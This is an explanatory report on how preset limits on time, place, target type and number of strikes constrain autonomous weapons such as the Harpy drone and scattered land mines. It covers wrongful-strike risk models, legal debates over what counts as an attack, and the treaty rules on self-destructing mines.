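# Preset limits on autonomous weapons by time, place and type of target

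## What can be fixed before an autonomous weapon is launched?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator. The category includes weapons as old as land mines, as well as the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles and the drones that circle over an area until they detect something to attack. These weapons don't need artificial intelligence. Many run on ordinary software, and a simple pressure mine has no software at all.

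The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains the mechanism that autonomous weapons share in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, weight, movement or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile (the set of readings that stands for, say, a type of tank). The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where.

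The user can narrow what an autonomous weapon might do by setting limits on time, place or type of target before launch. These preset limits work without a link to the operator. The other way to control a weapon is real-time oversight, in which a person watches the weapon or its surroundings during the mission and can stop or redirect it. Militaries usually combine the two. By the ICRC's account, they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception to this pattern.

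### One strike, from planning to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead and finds and attacks air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air over an area and destroys itself when it strikes.

Suppose an air force wants to use the Harpy drone to clear a corridor through defended airspace. Its planners choose the launch time, the region over which the drone will circle, and which radars count as targets. The drone identifies these radars using a library of signals it carries. The planners do not need to know where the radars are, which IAI advertises as a selling point. They do need to judge what else in the region might emit a matching signal, and who lives or works near the places where a radar might stand, because no one can reconsider these questions after launch. The last human decision is to launch the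 drone, which a crew does from a canister on land or on a ship.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described what happens after launch in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). In its autonomous mode, the Harpy loiters for up to nine hours, waiting for an emission that matches the library, then homes in on the source and attacks. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), lists much the same steps and markets the weapon as "fire and forget". At launch, the crew has not chosen the specific radar or the exact time and place of the attack, which depend on where and when the weapon detects a matching signal. If a truck-mounted radar switches on beside a school in the eighth hour, the seeker detects the radio emission, which carries no information about the school.

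The ICRC objects to calling this last step the weapon's decision, as some people do. It holds that a human always makes the decision to attack, and that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a person can assess anything. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. If it is right, a commander who launches a Harpy has to be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the region and at any time during the nine hours. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small, which is the basic legal case for preset limits.

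### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. People use its definitions well beyond the Pentagon. An *autonomous* weapon is the kind described above, although the directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

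A limit on the type of target leaves a weapon autonomous, however narrow the type. Under the definition, a specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, and neither would a model of radar, so a Harpy would still be autonomous even if a person gave it a short list of radar models to attack.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw once a weapon is in flight. A fire-and-forget homing missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts the HARM, a missile of this sort, with the Harpy. Both home in on air defences, but a person directs the HARM. Much of the difference between the two is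 the time each has to find a target, which for the HARM is only a short flight.

The selection of a target can become outdated before the weapon arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Sometimes a weapon's category also depends on a setting. IAI sells the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop.

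### Time, place, type of target, and number

A time limit stops the weapon from striking after a set period. For example, a munition may shut itself down two hours after launch. A limit on place restricts where the weapon can fire, so a patrol drone may fire only inside a rectangle of coordinates around an airfield. A limit on type of target restricts what can trigger a strike. A ship's gun, for instance, may fire only at objects with the speed and heading of an incoming missile.

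The ICRC also wants limits on the scale of an operation, which is most obviously measured by the number of strikes. The Harpy can strike only once, because detonating its single warhead destroys it. A robotic gun turret could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

An autonomous weapon strikes wrongly when something it should not hit matches its target profile and is inside the preset area during the preset period. A smaller area or a shorter period makes this less likely. A narrower profile excludes more of the wrong objects, but it does not protect a school next to a genuine radar from a strike on the radar.

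Limits on the weapon do not control who enters the area where it operates, so militaries also take measures around that area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists fences and warning signs around minefields, and radio and radar measures that keep civilian aircraft and ships away from air-defence weapons. The signs and fences around minefields did not protect civilians effectively, and the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines.

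### Fuel, code and orders

Something has to enforce each limit. It can be the physics of the weapon, its software, or the orders that its crew follows.

| Limit on | Physics | Software | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Fuel or battery runs out | A timer ends the search | Crew launches only during an agreed window |
| Place | Maximum range | A geofence, meaning a stored boundary that the weapon may not cross or fire beyond | Crew launches only into an agreed zone |
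| Type of target | A seeker that senses only radio emissions | A library of permitted signals | Crew fires only when the selected target is alone in the seeker's view |
| Number of strikes | A single warhead | A counter that locks the gun | Crew launches no more than a set number |

A software fault can defeat any limit set in software. A timer with a coding error may never expire, and a boundary with one wrong digit encloses the wrong place. Physical limits still hold when the software fails. An aircraft can't fly without fuel, and a mine whose fuse needs battery power stops working when the battery runs out. But physical limits are loose. An aircraft may be able to fly for nine hours when the commander wants only forty minutes, and software or the crew then has to enforce the shorter limit.

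SIPRI notes that some existing weapons have fail-safes that deactivate the weapon, cancel the mission or destroy the munition if it enters a situation its programming does not allow. These help, but one fault can disable both the fail-safe and the boundary it backs up if they rely on the same software and position data.

A bug in the weapon cannot change the orders given to its crew, but it can make the assumptions behind those orders false. A crew that follows its procedure and fires only when the selected tank is alone ahead still depends on the seeker switching on at the right moment. Orders also fail through human error, which the Department of Defense lists among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors, jamming and spoofing (false signals that an enemy feeds to a sensor).

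Still, orders can restrict a weapon considerably. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself. But an operator must make the final call on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites. The drone's design and operating procedure together limit what could be an autonomous weapon to semi-autonomous use.

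### Why militaries give up the link

The enemy often jams the link between a drone and its operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, also of CSIS, argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that dependence on a continuous link is the critical weakness of today's drones. Terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can also cut the link, and without it most drones crash or drift off course. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can operate where radio control is impossible and that reportedly selects its own targets.

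A partial solution is to let software handle some of the flying while a person still picks the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and software on the drones could adjust their flight path if the signal dropped. This helps only if the link lasts long enough for an operator to pick a target.

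Speed can also prevent a person from approving each strike. SIPRI found that existing autonomous weapons typically fire when the time between identifying a target and striking it is too short for a person to act, as with an incoming missile. Speed alone is no reason to cut the link between weapon and operator, because the operator of a ship's defensive gun can still watch the engagement and suspend it without approving each shot. Preset limits matter most for weapons such as a loitering munition far behind enemy lines, which may have no operator able to do this.

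Then there is the number of people. Bondar and Mande count three to six for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Research on safe supervision offers little relief. SIPRI cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that a team of robots needs:

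N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Murphy and Burke's formula requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer, so ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single human operator. That operator cannot watch every drone in the way Murphy and Burke meant, so whatever keeps each drone within its limits has to be largely automatic.

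### The one-hour rule of 1907

Governments agreed to a time limit on some weapons long before weapons had software. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 regulates automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The hour starts when human control ends, so the time limit restricts the mine once the person no longer can.

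The convention has rough counterparts of the other limits too. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, which amounts to a limit on place. A torpedo must become harmless when it misses, which limits it to one attempt. The duty is weaker for anchored mines that stay moored. The parties undertook to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time" and, if nobody was watching them any longer, to announce the danger zones to shipowners once military needs allowed.

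The convention provides almost no evidence about whether such limits work. It binds only when every belligerent is a party, and states without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, which reviews state practice through both world wars and after, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since it was signed. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact. The article nonetheless concludes that the convention has influenced the customary law on sea mines. A 1996 protocol extended the idea of a built-in expiry to land mines.

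The one-hour rule replaces a human supervisor with a timer, which can't do everything a supervisor can. Someone watching the Harpy's flight could call off the strike on noticing that the radar belongs to a neutral ship, that refugees have stopped beside it, that a ceasefire began an hour ago, or that the weapon is malfunctioning. A timer can't detect any of these problems, though it does limit how long they can matter. The laws of war require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Which of a supervisor's tasks, then, can a preset limit perform?

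## How does a time limit reduce the risk of a wrongful strike?

A time limit caps the number of encounters in which the weapon could strike the wrong object and how out of date the commander's knowledge can become before a strike. Richard Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, describes an "envelope" of time and space in which sensing, analysis and the use of force happen without human engagement, and a timer shortens that envelope. Military engineers have worked out the effect on encounters in some detail. The effect on knowledge is harder to measure, and lawyers disagree about what it implies.

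### Counting encounters

Suppose a drone is searching for a type of military truck in a district where ordinary trucks also drive. Each time it meets an ordinary truck, there is a small chance that it attacks. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

N = λtp

where λ is the number of lookalikes the drone meets per hour, t is the number of hours it is active, and p is the chance that any one encounter ends in a wrongful strike. If lookalikes turn up at random at a steady average rate, and the outcome of each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

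1 − e^(−N)

Suppose the drone meets three lookalikes an hour and has a 1% chance of wrongly striking each one (p = 0.01). With a half-hour limit, the expected number of wrongful strikes, N, is 0.015, and the chance of at least one is about 1.5%. With a 24-hour limit, N is 0.72 and the chance is about 51%.

A time limit on each weapon does not cap the total risk from a fleet. If a commander launches a hundred of these drones for half an hour each, N is 1.5 and the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 78%. To bring the fleet's risk down to the 1.5% of a single drone, the commander would have to cut each drone's active time to 18 seconds. So the rules need to limit both how long each weapon is active and how many are launched, or else limit total weapon-hours.

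These figures are somewhat too high for a weapon with one warhead, because it may hit a genuine target first, which would end its search. They also exclude harm to bystanders near a genuine target.

### From seconds to hours

The table applies the same λ and p to active times typical of different weapons.

| Time able to strike | Example | N | Chance of at least one wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|---|
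| 20 seconds | One engagement by a ship's close-in gun | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 5 minutes | The flight of a homing missile | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 9 hours | The Harpy's longest loiter | 0.27 | 24% |

In reality, λ and p differ greatly between these weapons. A gun set to fire only at incoming missiles encounters very few lookalikes on the open sea, while a missile that flies for five minutes over a motorway may encounter dozens.

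Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, operates without operator input through the whole sequence, from searching for a target to checking whether it was destroyed. Each burst takes seconds, but if the crew leaves such a gun in automatic mode for a six-hour watch, t is six hours. The narrow target profile and the operator who can stop the gun keep the risk down over that watch.

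### Where the encounter rate comes from

In the early 2000s the US military was developing wide area search munitions, expendable flying weapons meant to sweep a region and attack whatever their software classified as a target. Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the mathematics of their mistakes. In the model of Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, the encounter rate is the product of three quantities:

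λ = (lookalikes per square kilometre) × (width of the strip the sensor covers) × (speed)

Multiplying this by t gives the density of lookalikes times the area searched, so a time limit works by limiting area if the weapon keeps flying over new ground. A munition that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 500 metres wide covers 50 square kilometres in an hour. If there were one lookalike in roughly every 17 square kilometres, it would meet three in that hour. A munition twice as fast would meet twice as many in the same time, so a limit set in minutes becomes less strict as weapons get faster.

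The calculation changes for a drone that circles over the same ground, because it has passed over every parked truck by the end of its first circuit. After that, much of the new risk comes from vehicles that arrive or radars that switch on.

David Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, combined the density of lookalikes and the chance of error into a single rate of false attacks per square kilometre. Earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. The rate depends on the place as much as on the weapon. Jacques expected it to be far lower in a search for Scud missile launchers in the desert than in a search for a command van around a highway intersection. A half-hour limit that keeps the risk of a wrongful strike low in the desert could therefore leave it far too high around the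 intersection.

Jacques was mainly concerned with wasted munitions. In an example with one target somewhere in 50 square kilometres, the chance of mission success began to drop rapidly once the rate of false attacks passed 0.01 per square kilometre. A rate of exactly 0.01 therefore seems tolerable by the military measure. But under the equations in the 2005 paper, a munition with that rate and a sensor that recognises the real target 80% of the time has about a 25% chance of attacking a false target.

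Kish and colleagues let the mission planner set a ceiling on the chance of a false attack. They built on a 2004 chapter by Jacques and Pachter, which treated quantities such as the density of lookalikes as constant over the flight. In one of their examples, the munition would pass an average of 25 lookalikes if it completed its search. With the sensor setting that maximises hits, it attacks the real target 53.5% of the time and a false one 31.8% of the time. A 20% ceiling on false attacks requires a stricter setting, which lowers the chance of attacking the real target to 48.3%. That seems a modest reduction.

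Stopping early matters more when the planner knows roughly where the target is. In another example, the munition spirals outwards from the target's estimated position. If it must search a large circle with one fixed sensor setting, the 20% ceiling cuts the chance of attacking the real target from 61.5% to 5.7%. Performance improves substantially if the sensor can switch off partway through, because far from the estimated position there are as many lookalikes as there are near it but hardly any chance of finding the target. The lower the ceiling, the earlier the sensor should switch off. This is a strong engineering argument for a time limit shorter than the weapon's fuel would allow.

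In the same work, the optimal munition becomes less selective towards the end of its flight if the target could be anywhere and there is no ceiling on false attacks. Kish and colleagues call this tactic "go for broke". An expendable weapon in its last minute loses almost no search time by attacking a doubtful target. A tight ceiling on false attacks largely removes the effect, but a designer who added a timer and then optimised only for hits could make the final minutes the most dangerous.

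These results all come from modelling. Jacques compared the equations with a simulation and found differences of under 6%, but the simulation shared most of the equations' assumptions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the equations hold on real battlefields.

### When errors are not independent

The formula for the chance of at least one wrongful strike assumes that each encounter is independent of the others. Jacques points out that this is false when several weapons operate over the same ground, because they all encounter the same objects.

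Jacques gives an example with three kinds of lookalike, which fool the sensor 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, in a mix that averages 10%. If one munition wrongly classifies an object as a target, that object is more likely than before to be of the most deceptive kind, so the chance that a second munition makes the same error rises to 14.5%. This correlation comes entirely from the differences between the objects and involves no malfunction.

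A shared software fault can have a much larger effect. Suppose the hundred drones all run the same code, and there is a 1% chance of conditions that make it mistake every ordinary truck for a military one, but it otherwise makes no errors. The average p is still 0.01, and if the drones can fire repeatedly, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still 1.5. The chance of at least one falls from 78% to about 1%, but when the fault appears, it causes around 150 wrongful strikes.

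In this case, a shorter time limit hardly changes the chance that something goes wrong, but it reduces the scale of the harm, since halving the active time halves the number of trucks the drones encounter. Launching the drones in small batches and checking the results of each batch would help more.

Redundancy has the same problem. Jacques modelled pairs of munitions that attack only when both classify an object as a target. If their errors are independent, a 1% chance of error for each munition becomes a 0.01% chance that both are wrong. But if they share a blind spot, both would make the same error, and the second munition would not prevent the strike.

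### Knowledge that goes out of date

A commander can only estimate λ and p at launch, and the estimates become less reliable over time. According to Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that campaigns on the control of weapons, this is because people and objects enter or leave the area in ways nobody could anticipate, and the commander's intentions may change. The group adds that longer operation means less control only when the environments are equally complex, since a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

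A strike can become wrongful without any sensor error. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military target once the formation deploys elsewhere. The building looks the same as before, so a weapon that arrives six hours later could strike it while working as its designers intended.

Information about some targets goes out of date faster than information about others. A warship will still be a military target a week later, but a farmhouse that soldiers are using may stop being one by evening. According to SIPRI (2023), most experts at a workshop it held thought that autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature raise fewer problems, because people can judge such targets further in advance.

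Good reconnaissance can keep information about a target area accurate for longer. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan used surveillance to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a baseline of normal civilian activity. The American research organisation CNA (2018) found that this and related measures seemed to reduce civilian casualties without apparently making the missions less effective. People directed those operations, so the finding supports careful planning, not autonomous weapons as such. But a planner with such a baseline could set an autonomous weapon's time limit to end before a local market opens, which is better than choosing a round number of hours.

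There are then two candidate limits, and the shorter one should govern. The first comes from the formula. If the commander accepts at most N_max expected wrongful strikes, the longest permissible time is

t = N_max / (λp)

which is half an hour in the worked example if N_max is 0.015. The second is the time for which the commander's picture of the area stays accurate. If a school lets out in ten minutes, the limit is ten minutes.

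### How long can one attack last?

Under the laws of war, many of a commander's duties apply to each "attack", so each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but sets no maximum length for them. A government might therefore treat a week of autonomous strikes as one attack and claim that one assessment at the start was enough.

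Governments and experts disagree about what counts as an attack. According to SIPRI, the United States holds that a single firing of a weapon may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Some participants in SIPRI's workshop held that every shot is an attack. The United States also accepts some unpredictability about when and where a weapon will apply force, provided the weapon keeps to its target profile and a predetermined area. SIPRI's summary of this condition does not mention duration.

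Article 36 (2015) argued at a UN meeting that an attack can include several uses of force but must be limited in time and space tightly enough for the commander to gather and assess information about the context. The group explained the danger of looser limits in a 2016 paper. If lawyers assess a whole campaign by its broad expected results, they can approve it even though it contains individual strikes that would be illegal on their own. On this view, a person must make a new judgement before a weapon moves from one attack to the next.

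Merel Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argues that the focus on the weapon and the single attack is too narrow. NATO selects targets through a six-phase cycle that starts with political guidance, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work. Human control is spread across the whole cycle. This is a fair description of how militaries operate, and it explains why the last person to press a button may not be the one whose judgement matters most. But judgements made early in the cycle can still be out of date by the time of the attack. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian manuals do not let commanders rely on an approved target list alone, and require them to keep reassessing the target until the attack.

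The ICRC dates an attack from the weapon's activation. It draws support for this from the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC also treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, so a turret that fires at ten vehicles carries out ten attacks, all of which began at activation. One commander's assessment can cover all ten, but only if it allows for every relevant change that the commander could reasonably foresee.

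Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object the weapon will hit, and no one has identified that object yet. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Verification therefore continues until the engagement, and the machine does some of it. If Sari is right, a short time limit keeps the commander's checks up to date but cannot complete the verification. The duty requires only what is feasible, so how much checking a commander must build in is open to argument.

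Jonathan Kwik (2024), of the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a middle course that counts strikes close together in time and space as one attack. In Kwik's example, a commander activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, and it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik counts five, presumably one for the platoon and one for each of the four scattered tanks.

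Kwik's test seems the most sensible of these, because a commander's knowledge also becomes less reliable with distance in time and space, but it doesn't give a limit in minutes. SIPRI found that some governments and experts want limits on loitering time, but that there is no agreement on the conditions under which a commander can no longer foresee a weapon's effects. The laws of war also don't set a maximum failure rate, which would supply a value for N_max. SIPRI researchers had earlier listed how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether someone must keep it up to date, as open questions. Governments did agree on a number for one type of autonomous weapon, the land mine scattered from aircraft or artillery.

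## What do the treaty rules on self-destructing mines require?

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), usually called the amended Mines Protocol, limits how long some land mines may stay dangerous. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Governments adopted it on 3 May 1996, and it came into force on 3 December 1998. They had failed to agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to the Ottawa Treaty, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). More than 100 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, none of which joined the Ottawa ban.

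The strictest time limits apply to remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter over an area. According to a U.S. Congress document, the original 1980 protocol allowed an army either to record accurately where such mines fell or to fit each one with a mechanism that made it harmless. The 1996 version requires both for scattered anti-personnel mines.

### Ten thousand scattered mines

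Paragraph 3 of the Protocol's Technical Annex allows at most 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, called self-deactivation, which disables it when an essential component such as a battery permanently runs out. With both mechanisms, at most one in 1,000 of all activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up may fail in about 1% of the mines whose self-destruction failed:

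0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The 1% applies to mines that have already failed to self-destruct, and these may not be typical. Suppose a manufacturer tests the batteries of ordinary mines and finds that 1% still work after 120 days, or 100 in a batch of 10,000. If these 100 are spread evenly, about 10 will be in the 1,000 mines that failed to self-destruct. But one fault could cause both failures, for instance a bad circuit that stops the clock and draws almost no current. In that case, all 100 could be in those 1,000 mines.

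| In a batch of 10,000 mines | Failures unrelated | Failures with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that fail to self-destruct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mines with long-lived batteries | 100 | 100 |
| Mines still working after 120 days | 10 | 100 |

With the shared cause, the batch exceeds the combined limit of one in 1,000 tenfold and so breaks the rule, even though each mechanism seemed good enough when tested alone. The manufacturer would discover this only by testing complete mines for the full 120 days. To show with 90% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 still works, it would have to test about 2,300 mines and find none working. For the 10% limit, 22 mines would be enough if all of them self-destructed on time. The Protocol sets the two limits as a standard for design and construction, but it doesn't specify a level of confidence or require any such test.

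The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended ratification and singled out the back-up for praise. It argued in *Amended Mines Protocol* (1999) that a poorly made battery-powered mine will stop working sooner than expected, so even a country with little technology can make one that fails safely. This is a good argument about weak batteries, but it does not cover a fault that makes the battery last longer.

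A deactivated mine still contains its explosive. Of the 10,000 mines, 990 deactivated ones may remain among 10 live ones, and a farmer who finds one can't easily tell which kind it is. The time limits therefore don't remove the need for clearance. The Protocol requires the parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain minefields "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tampers with it. The Protocol forbids using a self-deactivating mine with such a device if the device can still work after the mine has deactivated.

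The Protocol lets a scattered mine stay active for as long as 30 days, compared with nine hours for a Harpy drone, and a child's footstep can set off an ordinary pressure mine just as a soldier's can. The Protocol also sets no limit on the number of mines, so an army could scatter a million and still comply if 1,000 were working after 120 days. These rules do much more to prevent deaths after a war than wrongful strikes during it. They are strict as protection after a war, since a mine without a timer typically stays active for 30 years, according to the Senate committee.

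An army can choose a shorter time. The committee reported that American self-destructing mines could be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and that the vast majority were set to 4 hours. One reason is that armies often need to cross their own minefields.

### Timers or guards

Under Article 5, anti-personnel mines placed by hand must meet the same limits as scattered ones unless the army marks the edge of the minefield, protects it with a fence or by other means, and has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out. Mines in such a minefield need no timer, but the army must clear them before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. President Clinton described these rules to the Senate in a letter in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997).

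Armies have no such choice with scattered mines. These must have the timer and the back-up even if they land inside a guarded fence, presumably because they usually land where the army has nobody to guard them. The Protocol makes an exception for mines launched from a land-based system less than 500 metres away, which do not count as remotely delivered if the army follows Article 5 and the other relevant rules.

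Article 5 is a precedent for treating a preset limit as an alternative to human supervision, but the supervision involved is limited. Soldiers watch an area and keep civilians out. They do not have to identify each person who approaches a mine or be able to switch the mines off. The article therefore supports the claim that a timer can replace guards around a danger zone, which is much weaker than the claim that a timer can replace an operator who can stop a particular strike.

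Guards and timers also fail for different reasons. Colin King of the consultancy Fenix Insight compared them at a 2015 meeting in Geneva, recorded in UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015). Fences and monitoring depend on the discipline of the army that laid the mines and its willingness to keep watch after the war. People may remove the fences before the mines are cleared. A self-destruct mechanism can malfunction in battle conditions that tests cannot simulate. King considered self-deactivation the most reliable safeguard and preferred a combination of safeguards. Article 5, however, accepts guards without timers.

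A minefield protected only by guards may be left unwatched if the enemy drives them away. Article 5 excuses an army that is forced out of an area from its duties to guard and clear the minefield until it regains control. Forces that capture the area must restore the protections as far as feasible, but the mines stay active in the meantime. Timers would keep running no matter who held the area.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, also records how some governments have declared they interpret these duties. Russia holds that a state border can mark part of a minefield's edge in some circumstances, such as when armed intruders repeatedly try to cross it. South Korea interprets the end of "active hostilities" as the moment when a stable peace replaces the armistice on the Korean peninsula, which indefinitely postpones the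 general duty to clear mines there.

Article 5 has a separate rule for directional mines, which stand on or above the ground and throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. An army may use them without a fence or markings for up to 72 hours if they are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. The United States considers it enough to observe the routes by which people could approach. The Protocol requires both a time limit and human presence, but the mine needs no mechanism to enforce the limit, so the unit has to remember to remove the mines or put up a fence.

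### Records and warnings

The Protocol is less exact about where scattered mines may end up than about how long they may last. When an army places mines by hand, it must record the exact position of each mine whenever feasible, or of each row if it lays them in rows. For scattered mines, it need only record the estimated area, normally by the coordinates of its corners, and mark that area on the ground when feasible.

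The record for scattered mines includes their number and types, when the army laid them and how long their timers run. A clearance team can use it to work out when the mines should have destroyed themselves, but not which ones failed to. After the fighting, each side must share its records with the other side and the UN. But while either side still has forces on the other's territory, each may withhold its records for security reasons.

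An army must give effective advance warning before it scatters mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". This exception could matter a great deal, because armies often scatter mines to block an enemy that is already moving, and a public warning would reveal to the enemy which route to avoid.

### Delays and exclusions

On joining, a state could defer the time limits for up to nine years for mines made before the Protocol came into force. Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine did so, although Belarus deferred only the rule for mines placed by hand. During the deferral, older scattered mines needed only one of the two mechanisms. UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006) reports that six states used this option and that the nine-year period would end on 3 December 2007.

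Clinton thought the transition periods were longer than necessary and the verification provisions were weaker than the United States had proposed. The Protocol provides for consultations between governments and requires them to punish serious violations, but it does not provide for inspections. A minority of the Senate committee warned that it would be virtually impossible to verify whether mines already scattered met the limits.

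The Protocol applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. It excludes riots, isolated acts of violence and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A separate clause preserves each government's responsibility to maintain law and order "by all legitimate means". Matheson (1997), in *The Revision of the Mines Protocol*, traces the wording of both provisions to a 1977 treaty on civil wars. President Reagan told the Senate that recognising governments' authority in this way was essential to persuading states to accept that treaty.

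This leaves other law to determine whether using mines against rioters is lawful. Austria, Belgium, Denmark and several other parties have declared that they will observe at all times the provisions that can apply in peacetime. Without such a commitment, a time limit written for armed conflict may not bind police or border guards who use the same device in peacetime.

### The failed limit for anti-vehicle mines

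The rules are much looser for mines designed to destroy vehicles. Under Article 6(3), scattered anti-vehicle mines must have a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation (disabling the mine without blowing it up), along with a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible". The mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose. The article gives no number of days or failure rate, so an army decides how long that purpose lasts. The Protocol sets no limit on the active life of anti-vehicle mines placed by hand.

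The United States and Denmark began trying to close this gap in 2001. According to Boese's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, 31 states eventually sponsored a proposal to require self-destruction and self-deactivation for all anti-vehicle mines outside marked areas. The mines would also have to be detectable. A group of government experts worked on the proposal for several years, but the CCW generally operates by consensus, and in November 2005 China and Russia led the opposition to starting formal negotiations. Russia questioned whether anti-vehicle mines endangered civilians, and China argued that the changes would be too difficult and expensive.

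The Brazilian diplomat Carlos Antonio da Rocha Paranhos coordinated the talks in 2006 and tried to find a compromise. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) sets out three options for active life and detectability. States could accept binding rules, choose whether to be bound by optional annexes, or treat the rules as voluntary best practice. The draft limits resembled those for anti-personnel mines. At most 10% of mines could fail to self-destruct within 45 days, and at most one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. The binding version let states defer the rules for up to 12 years.

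The draft also copied the choice between timers and guards, but weakened it. Article 5 requires both monitoring by soldiers and a fence or other protection. Under the draft, an area counted as marked if it had either one, so a fence without guards could have exempted a minefield from the time limit.

Even this did not produce agreement, and the conference adopted no protocol. Some delegations said binding limits could damage essential defences for a marginal humanitarian benefit. According to the CCW Review Conference's *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008), Pakistan maintained at the final meeting in November 2006 that deminers did not need anti-vehicle mines to have self-destruct or self-deactivation features. China wanted a balance between humanitarian concerns and national security. Some 20 states, including the United States, declared that they would follow similar rules as national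 policy, but these declarations do not bind other states.

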